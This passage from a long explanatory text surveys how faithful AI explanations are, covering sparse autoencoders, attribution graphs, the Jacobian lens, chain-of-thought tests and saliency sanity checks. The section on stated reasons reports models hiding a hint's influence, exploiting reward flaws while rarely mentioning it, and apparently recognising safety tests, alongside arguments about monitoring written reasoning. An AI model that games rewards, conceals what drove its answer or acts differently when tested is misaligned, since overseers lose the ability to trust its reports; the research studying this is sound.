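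As with deleting inputs, changing one unit may have no effect if another carries the same information. Interventions can also create states that never occur naturally, such as a hidden unit set to 1 for an applicant with a missed payment. This is harmless in the refusal network, where no later unit receives the missed payment separately, but in a deep network, later layers may respond to the inconsistency itself. A developer can check for this by making changes of the same size in random directions. If those change the output just as often, the original result is weak evidence about the concept.

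### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features without anyone choosing them in advance, as probes and concept vectors require. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, a particular pattern across many units. Under this hypothesis, only a few features are active at a time.

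Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard method, which works as follows on a language model:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), record the list of activations x at one layer.
2. Use an encoder to turn x into a much longer list z = ReLU(W·x + c), where W is a grid of weights and c a list of constants. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and most entries should be 0.
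3. Use a decoder to rebuild the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its activity and adding up the results: x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …, plus a constant.
4. Train both parts to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + …). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises activity.

To label a feature, people usually collect passages in which it is active and ask another language model what they have in common.

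Suppose, for example, that x has two entries and the decoder has three directions: (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The decoder can rebuild x = (3,4) exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third. The total activity is 7 with the first two directions and 5 with the third, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses only the third. If the network had computed 3 and 4 as separate quantities, the autoencoder would have merged them.

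The penalty can also make a feature miss some of the cases it seems to cover. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of India and Asia. Every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, so an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for India and another for "Asia except India". Similarly, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be active on 95% of such tokens but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because other features represent those instead. Someone who relied on the label would be wrong about those tokens without any warning.

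### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for a layer's activations, and developers usually judge its fidelity by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reconstructs. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high explained variance means the features are right. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on these activations.

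When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, largely the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 true features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

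Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed or restricted some parts at random values. These are their main scores, where higher is better.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
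| How well individual features detect known properties | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The constrained autoencoders could still learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, which leaves it plenty of room to become useful. The other versions fixed the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights completely but let the rest of the autoencoder adapt, and they also remained competitive. The results show that a developer cannot use these scores alone as evidence of having found the model's own features, but they do not show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

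### Features that change with the random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed in their random start shared only 30% of their features. If the features belonged to the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again.

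In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, to see which features reappear across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. This 75% and the other study's 30% could both be correct, because the models and autoencoder sizes differ.

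Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. The sets of unstable features they removed were four times as large, to allow for those features being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, so many unstable features seem to track fragments of spelling.

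The unstable features are not just noise, because as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divides that region differently, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A developer who finds an interesting feature should train several autoencoders to check whether it reappears. If it does not, the region may still be real, but the feature's label describes one arbitrary way of dividing it.

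### Autoencoders trained on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a further test, which compares trained language models with copies that have random parameters. The models came from the Pythia family and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on both the trained models and the random copies, and had a language model label a sample of 100 features from each. To score a label, they gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks were in the right places for that feature.

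In many settings, especially with larger models, features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. A control, which gave every occurrence of a token new random numbers, scored close to chance.

The control suggests why, because a network with random parameters still starts from the same numbers each time it receives the word "nature". An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that word, so the label "active on the word 'nature'" is easy to get right. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave this explanation, and Heap and colleagues' measurements support it. Features in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature can therefore get a high label score,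 meaning that people can predict when it is active, even if the network has learned nothing.

*SAEBench* responds directly to the experiment by comparing autoencoders trained on a real Pythia model with ones trained on its random counterpart. Those trained on the real model did only slightly better on label scores, but clearly better on most tests that used known properties. One of these tests trains a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it confuses profession with gender, and then removes the autoencoder features related to gender. If the autoencoder is good, this makes the classifier better at identifying professions. Part of the difference comes from the networks themselves, since a probe applied directly to the activations, with no autoencoder, was right 94% of the time on the trained network and 84% on the random one.

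The two results are compatible. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders capture nothing from trained models. Their finding limits what an average label score can prove, so a developer who reports such a score should also report the score for a randomised network.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations in one place, but not how the network computes one set of features from another. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, addresses this with a replacement model. A transformer alternates attention steps with small networks called multi-layer perceptrons. The replacement model swaps these perceptrons for a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the activations at one layer and uses sparse features to approximate what the perceptrons at that layer and later ones would add.

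A replacement model is a surrogate, so its fidelity to the original matters. The researchers' largest replacement for an 18-layer language model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts (the texts given to a model to continue or answer). The features alone therefore cannot be relied on to explain any given output.

To explain one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version of the model. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and add error terms, which are numbers that correct whatever the features get wrong at each step. The local version then produces exactly the original output, but only because they built it to do so. For example, the poor surrogate for the refusal network scores 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise. With an error term, it reproduces every score the network gives. For an applicant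 with high debt alone, however, the features contribute 0 and the error term contributes the whole score of 1, so the surrogate matches the score without explaining it. Because the attention weights are copied, the local version also cannot show why the model attended to one word and ignored another.

The open-source program *circuit-tracer* makes attribution graphs by computing the direct effect of each active feature, error term and input token on the other features and on the output. Before interpreting the features, a reader should check how much of the effect on the output passes through error terms.

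The researchers then test the graph by changing features in the original model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. When the researchers replace the Texas features with features for California, the answer becomes "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the match rate because the original model produces the new answer. The result supports the Texas step for this prompt, but it doesn't show that the graph includes every important step.

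Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are better than a new user should expect.

### Reading the words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This tool estimates which words an activation generally makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. It needs neither an autoencoder nor labels.

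1. For a layer in the middle of the model, compute how a slight change in the activations at one token would change the last layer's activations at that token and later ones.
2. Average these slopes over many tokens in 1,000 passages to get a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply the current activations h by J, rescale the result, and apply U, the weights with which the model itself turns its last layer into a score for each token: U·norm(J·h).
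4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials on the model Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

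An exchange could succeed because any representation of "spider" would have worked. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens and split each into two parts, one that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. They tried exchanging each part in two tasks on Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the model had to name an item it had thought of, such as a sport, and an exchange succeeded if the new item was among the five most likely outputs. In the second, the model had to answer a two-step question, and an exchange succeeded if the answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely output.

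| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the separate concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The lens part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first task and 10% to 15% in the second, and the remainder accounted for the rest. Holding the lens part at its original value reduced the remainder's success rate on two-step questions from 28% to 6%. Explained variance can therefore be misleading as a measure of fidelity. The part of the activations that the lens can express never exceeded 10% of their total variance, so an autoencoder could rebuild 90% of the variance and still lose much of what determines the model's answers.

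The lens can also show information that the model isn't using. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens might have assumed that it controlled all three responses.

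An empty reading is equally hard to interpret. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must have had some information about line length while continuing the text, in a form the lens did not show.

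Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic lens covers only single-token concepts and that its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. Exchanges also worked less reliably when the same method was tested more broadly, on questions about countries, months, animals and number words. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchanges. Most of this evidence comes from the company that trained the models, though *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, works through a small example on an open model.

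### Training a model to describe activations

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences (LatentQA in 2024 and activation oracles in 2025). A developer can then ask what the model being studied is planning, or whether it is hiding something, without choosing concepts in advance.

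Written descriptions of a model's activations are easy to read but hard to check. The activations contain a good deal of information about the text the model has just processed, so a second model that describes them could recover the text and predict what a sensible reader would think about it. The description might then sound right without reflecting anything the first model did. One check is to give another describing model only the text. If it does equally well, the activations have added nothing. A better check is to change the activations in line with the description and see whether the first model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

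Natural language autoencoders include a partial test of their descriptions. One model describes the activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The description therefore has to contain information about the activations, but not necessarily the information a person wants. For example, if the second model had memorised the bank's list of applicants, it could rebuild the activations perfectly from "the fourth applicant on the list", which omits both the missed payment and the debt.

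### Testing a model's stated reasons

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The network generates both kinds of text one token at a time, like any other output, and this process does not guarantee that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

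Researchers cannot compare the text with a complete record of the model's reasons, so they add a reason of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions that it relied on the hint.

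Anthropic researchers used this design in 2025 on two models that write out their reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They tried six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained without authorisation. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned doing so 25% of the time on average for Claude and 39% for R1. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint.

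Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, and the model can't be expected to credit the hint for those. Suppose a model changes 300 answers on four-option questions, switching to the hinted option 240 times and to the other two options 60 times in total. Chance then accounts for about 30 switches per option, so the hint caused about 210 of the 240. If the model mentions the hint 60 times, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 29% (60 of 210) instead of 25% (60 of 240). The researchers made a similar correction, so chance switching does not explain the low rates they found.

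Researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn a high reward by giving a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in nearly every case. In most of the tasks, their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time, so anyone relying on that reasoning to detect cheating would have missed almost all of it.

A mention rate of 25% measures only how often a model reports one influence, the hint that the researchers inserted. It does not mean that 75% of what the model writes is false, since a model might omit the hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. But the omission is serious when the hint decided the answer. A reader would see an argument for answer C and could not tell that the model would have chosen B without the hint.

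The Jacobian lens provides newer evidence that a model's text can leave out something important, but not a comparable rate. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Suppressing the activations linked to these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. A developer who read only the outputs might have thought the model was safer than it was.

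### When written reasoning is part of the computation

Following a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. But a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

A model can sometimes work through several steps without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any steps. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in successively later layers. The model might not need written working for a calculation this short, but it probably would for one with fifty steps.

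Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is much better evidence when a model needs it to complete the task. If a harmful plan takes many steps to work out, a model that cannot do so silently has to write down some of its reasoning, where a monitor can find it. This is a reason to read models' reasoning on hard tasks, even though the same models often fail to mention hints on easy ones. The argument weakens as models learn to do more within a single pass through their layers, and what they write may not stay readable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra.

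A developer can test whether a model's computation uses a particular piece of its written reasoning by editing that piece. Suppose the model has written "4 + 17 = 21" while solving a problem whose correct answer is 49. The developer can change 21 to 22 and let the model continue. An answer of 51, which follows from 22, would show that the model used the written number. An answer of 49 would mean that it either corrected the mistake or was not relying on the text, and what it writes next may help show which.

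Stated reasons for a decision need a similar test on the inputs. Suppose a bank used a language model that made the same decisions as the refusal network, and the model told applicant (1,1,1) that it had refused her because of her missed payment. To test this reason, the bank should run the model on an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment. A refusal would confirm that a missed payment is enough for a refusal. Removing only the missed payment from her application cannot test the reason, because her debt would still lead to a refusal.

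## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The bank could test its language model's stated reason with one extra run, because it was clear which result would contradict that reason. It is less clear what would contradict a heat map or a list of attributions, so people often look at a few examples and judge whether they seem sensible. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying VXAI* how this can mislead. If a heat map for a bird classifier highlights the bird, the model may be recognising birds and the map may be faithful. But the model may also be relying on the background while an unfaithful map hides this. If the map highlights the background, either the model or the map could be at fault.

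Comparing an explanation with human judgements does not show whether it is faithful. Sarpong and Commey describe the ERASER benchmark, for which people marked the words in a text that supported the right answer. Attribution methods that did well on automatic tests often failed to pick out those words. The methods may have misidentified the words the models used, or the models may have used different words from the ones people marked. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model, the input or the training data and comparing the explanation with what happens.

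### Randomising the model

A quick first check is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network, and its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that an edge detector would fail:

1. Compute the saliency map for the trained network.
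2. Replace the parameters of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for each layer below until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the rank correlation between their pixels or by SSIM, an index of how alike two images look.

If the map stays nearly the same throughout, it cannot be showing what the network has learned. In a related test, a new network trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

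Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU on the way back, failed. Its attractive pictures hardly changed even when every layer was random. A developer looking for faults could therefore get nearly the same crisp outline of a bird from a trained network and from one that had learned nothing.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The bird's outline was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation reflected this when they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

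The refusal network shows why signs matter. Suppose we keep its hidden unit but replace the other numbers at random, which gives

s = 0.2 + 0.7·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − 0.4·x3

For applicant (1,1,1), the gradient changes from (0, 0, 0.3) to (0, 0, −0.4), and it gives the correct slopes for both networks. The hidden unit is off for this applicant, so the slopes for her missed payment and debt are 0 whatever the network does with that unit's output. If the signs are ignored, the ranking is the same for both networks, which makes the gradient seem not to depend on the model.

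### What the randomisation test can get wrong

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the same thing happens in deep networks. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it. A faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised, so the two maps should have some similarity. Some networks also have connections that copy activations past a layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer. A faithful explanation should therefore have changed only partly, as the model did.

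The test also gives high scores to noise. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so a method that ignores the model and prints random dots gets a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success on the test. Binder and colleagues compared the results with those of an occlusion test, in which they covered regions of the image with a blurred copy and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on the occlusion test than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

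Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With plain gradients and with guided backpropagation, the maps for an untrained network highlighted both photographs, while the maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Their evidence, which consists largely of example maps on artificial tasks, shows that a method can fail the test on one set of images and pass on another, but not that guided backpropagation is reliable in general.

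A later version of the test compares only the trained network with a fully random one, which takes less computing. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula, in which ξ is the complexity of the explanation:

(ξ for the random network − ξ for the trained network) / ξ for the trained network

According to *REPEAT* (2024), a high positive value is good because a random network should produce scattered explanations and a trained one more focused ones. A method that prints random dots scores about 0 because its output is equally complex for both networks. An edge detector also scores 0. But a trained network that uses the whole image would have a complex explanation, which would lower the score.

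Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) treats lower values of this score as better, the opposite of *REPEAT*. It also reports that Grad-CAM scored at or near 0 on three versions of the randomisation test, and concludes that these versions are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

After testing a method on images that contain more than one object, a developer can reasonably reject it if its explanations stay the same when randomisation completely changes the model's outputs. Ranking the methods that pass requires other tests.

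### Removing inputs or keeping only some of them

Suppose an explanation picks out a set R of important inputs. Removing them should lower the score, and keeping only them should preserve it. The language researcher Jay DeYoung and his colleagues turned these two ideas into formulas in 2020. Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, and x is the case:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

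sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good. Despite its name, sufficiency is good when it is low, because the score has then fallen little.

Both formulas use only the list of important inputs. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the attributions themselves. A tester changes the inputs by some amount I, uses the attributions φ to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

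infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

When the change is a deletion, φ·I is the sum of the deleted inputs' attributions. Low infidelity is good.

For applicant (1,1,1), the gradient is (0, 0, 0.3), so its top input is the short history. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), so the missed payment and the debt tie for first, and we break the tie in favour of the missed payment. Deleting an input here means setting it to 0. Deleting the short history lowers the score from 1.3 to 1.0, while deleting the missed payment leaves it at 1.3. Keeping only the short history gives a score of 0.3, while keeping only the missed payment gives 1.0.

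| Test | Gradient | Shapley values | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the top input | 0.3 | 0 | Gradient |
| Sufficiency of the top input | 1.0 | 0.3 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, deleting one input at a time | 0 | 0.17 | Gradient |
| Infidelity, deleting all three inputs | 1 | 0 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, all seven possible deletions | 0.29 | 0.14 | Shapley |

If we take the top two inputs instead of one, the first two results reverse. Deleting the missed payment and the debt lowers the score by 1.0, so the Shapley values now do better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the short history and one of the other problems preserves the full score of 1.3, so the gradient now does better on sufficiency.

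No list of three numbers can predict the effect of all seven deletions, because separate numbers, like LIME's coefficients, cannot represent the joint effect of the missed payment and the debt. The attributions (0.375, 0.375, 0.175) come closest, with an infidelity of about 0.09, so no attribution method can achieve a lower infidelity than that.

With a removal curve, the tester does not have to choose how many inputs count as important. The tester deletes the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, records the total fall in the score at each step, and averages these falls. Counting the starting point as a fall of 0, the gradient's order gives falls of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, with an average of 0.48. The Shapley order gives 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.3, with a better average of 0.58, although the gradient was ahead after one deletion. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores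 the inputs in order. The Shapley order does better here too, with an average score of 0.83 against 0.73. Both curves depend only on the ranking, so attributions of (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and (500, 4, 3) would get the same result.

### When the altered input is unrealistic

Every deletion above produced an applicant who could exist, but covering the middle of a photograph with a grey square produces an image unlike anything most networks saw in training. The score may then fall because the image is strange rather than because the square hid something important.

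Replacing an input with an unrealistic value can badly distort a test. For example, the loan machine with three stored cases gives applicant (0,0,0) a score of −1.00. If a tester marks any one input as missing by setting it to 10, the altered case is so far from every stored applicant that all the similarities are practically 0, and the score moves to the machine's constant, 0.52. All three inputs therefore look equally important. With realistic values, a missed payment or high debt raises this applicant's score by 2.00, but a short history raises it by only 0.96.

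Testers can reduce the problem by filling gaps with a blurred copy of the image, as Binder and colleagues did, or with values that fit the remaining inputs, as Bley and colleagues did for support vector machines. But the choice of replacement can also affect the result. Blurring barely alters a patch of clear sky, so an explanation that correctly marks the sky as important would look wrong. Testers should therefore use at least two kinds of replacement and check whether the same explanation ranks first with each. They should also delete the same number of inputs at random. If that lowers the score just as much, the explanation picks out important inputs no better than chance.

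### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unfamiliar gaps is to train a new network on images that contain them. Sara Hooker and her colleagues proposed this in 2018 as ROAR, short for remove and retrain. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes how the tester removes a chosen percentage of the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and trains new classifiers on what is left. If the explanations picked out the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply as the percentage rises.

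However, the new classifier is a different model and may use information that the original ignored. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants based only on whether they have missed a payment, and the applicants in its records who have missed a payment are the same ones who have high debt. A correct explanation names the missed payment. When the tester removes that input and retrains, the new model uses debt instead and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct explanation as a failure.

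The gaps can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation method removes a patch on the left from every picture of a cat and on the right from every picture of a dog, the new classifier can tell cats from dogs by where the gap is. Its accuracy stays high even if the removed patches contained everything the original network used.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Comparing four explanation methods at five percentages, with three random starts each, takes 60 training runs. Because ROAR measures accuracy over a whole dataset, it gives little evidence of whether the explanation for one applicant is right. It is better suited to researchers comparing methods than to a bank checking the explanation for a refusal.

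### Planting a known answer

Testers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to rely on features they chose, so they know what a faithful explanation should show. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe inserting particular words into the training examples of one class, confirming that the trained model uses them, and checking whether the explanation ranks them near the top.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, a network estimated the age of a hand from an X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. They also planted other cues, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

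They confirmed that a model relied on a cue by adding it to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class and counting how many switched to that class. If more than 85% did, they called the model spurious. If fewer than 10% did so for every cue and class, they called it normal. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model in three ways:

| Comparison | What a bad result means |
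|---|---|
| The spurious model's explanation of an image with the cue, against the known answer | The method misses a cue that is in plain sight |
| Both models' explanations of images without the cue | If they look alike, a developer who has no image with the cue gets no warning |
| Both models' explanations of an image with the cue | If they look alike, the method may raise a false alarm about the normal model |

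Feature attributions and TCAV could detect the cue when the tester knew it and it was easy to see. They did less well with the blurred background. Attributions also raised false alarms by pointing to cues that the normal model did not use. When the tester did not know the cue, none of the methods, including one that ranked influential training cases, could reliably show that the model relied on it.

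The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and the researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious cues. No type of explanation helped participants detect the problem if they hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only TCAV showed evidence of helping, and only when the cues were visible.

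This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which saliency maps highlighted markers on the images. But those images contained the markers, and the researchers knew enough radiology to see that the markers were not signs of disease. Adebayo and colleagues likewise advise developers to explain images that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue favours. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspected.

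A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag may not need an explanation to check. The developer can test this directly by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many predictions change, as the researchers did to classify their models. Explanations would be most useful when nobody has a specific suspicion to test, but they performed worst in that situation.

### How a benchmark decides what the right answer is

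Newer benchmarks plant more complicated behaviour in models than reliance on a single cue. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) provides models whose internal mechanisms are known, including interactions between inputs, effects that cancel out and sudden jumps in the output. Each model is meant to work like a software unit test, which checks one small function at a time.

Knowing how a model works does not always settle what its attributions should be. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) tests nine methods on artificial images, tables and time series and finds significant limitations in them. It defines the correct attribution for each part of the input as the fall in the score when that part alone is removed. For applicant (1,1,1) this would be (0, 0, 0.3), so the gradient would be exactly right and the Shapley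 values would be wrong by 0.5 on two inputs. The benchmark therefore includes a decision about what attributions should mean. *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, makes the same decision when it defines a feature's importance score as faithful if it indicates how much the output changes when that feature is removed. By this definition, even exactly computed Shapley values would be unfaithful to the refusal network.

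*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a medical example with the same structure as the loan refusal. A note describes a patient in shock and having continuous seizures. Either problem alone makes the language model nearly certain that the patient needs immediate care. Deleting one word at a time understates the importance of one problem, while methods that remove words in combination identify both. If the benchmark had taken its correct answer from single deletions, it would have penalised the methods that found both problems.

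Testers must confirm that a model has learned what they planted, because an explanation that leaves out a rule is correct if the model ignores that rule. In the same study, the smallest of five models followed the rules it was given in only 33.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the best.

A good result on planted cues may not carry over to another model, because the planted cue usually dominates the decision, whereas a real model may combine many weak cues. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best under all conditions. It recommends choosing a method by its measured fidelity, not its reputation. For a bank, this means planting cues in a copy of its own model, trained on its own kind of data.

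### Why the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, offers a way to locate these disagreements by breaking a test into three components: the altered inputs compared with the original, the rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and the method of aggregating the results. The paper rebuilds eight published tests in this form, and five of them appear below.

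| Test | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The case without the chosen inputs | The score falls a lot | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The case with only the chosen inputs | The score stays high | None needed |
| Infidelity | The case after various changes | The predicted fall is close to the actual one | Average |
| Removal curve | The case without its top input, top two, and so on | The score falls a lot | Average |
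| Faithfulness correlation | The case without random sets of inputs, all of one size | The score falls more for sets with larger total attributions | Correlation |

Changing one component can reverse a result. For applicant (1,1,1), if faithfulness correlation removes one input at a time, the gradient gets the best possible score, 1, and the Shapley values get the worst, −1. Removing two at a time swaps the two scores.

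Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they can put the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity with a model that has four yes-or-no inputs and three candidate explanations, A, B and C:

| Explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
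|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test prefers a different explanation. The model is not especially strange, since switching on an input never lowers its score.

The paper argues that such disagreements arise because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. All eight tests judge whether an explanation is right about the model's scores, but an explanation that only lists "short credit history" does not specify how that history relates to the score. It could mean that the score depends on the short history, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the short history is enough to support the score, which sufficiency tests. For the refusal network, the first claim is true and the second is false. Someone has to decide which claim matters for the explanation's purpose, as the paper later does for the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

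### Whether the tests are simply unreliable

In a 2025 study, Miró-Nicolau and two co-authors drew a harsher conclusion from the disagreements, writing that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In their 2026 paper, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that several studies have found many widely used measures to be unstable from one experiment to another, which they attribute largely to the lack of a known correct answer. Lyu and colleagues write that researchers typically commit to one way of evaluating faithfulness, so findings from different studies are often incompatible.

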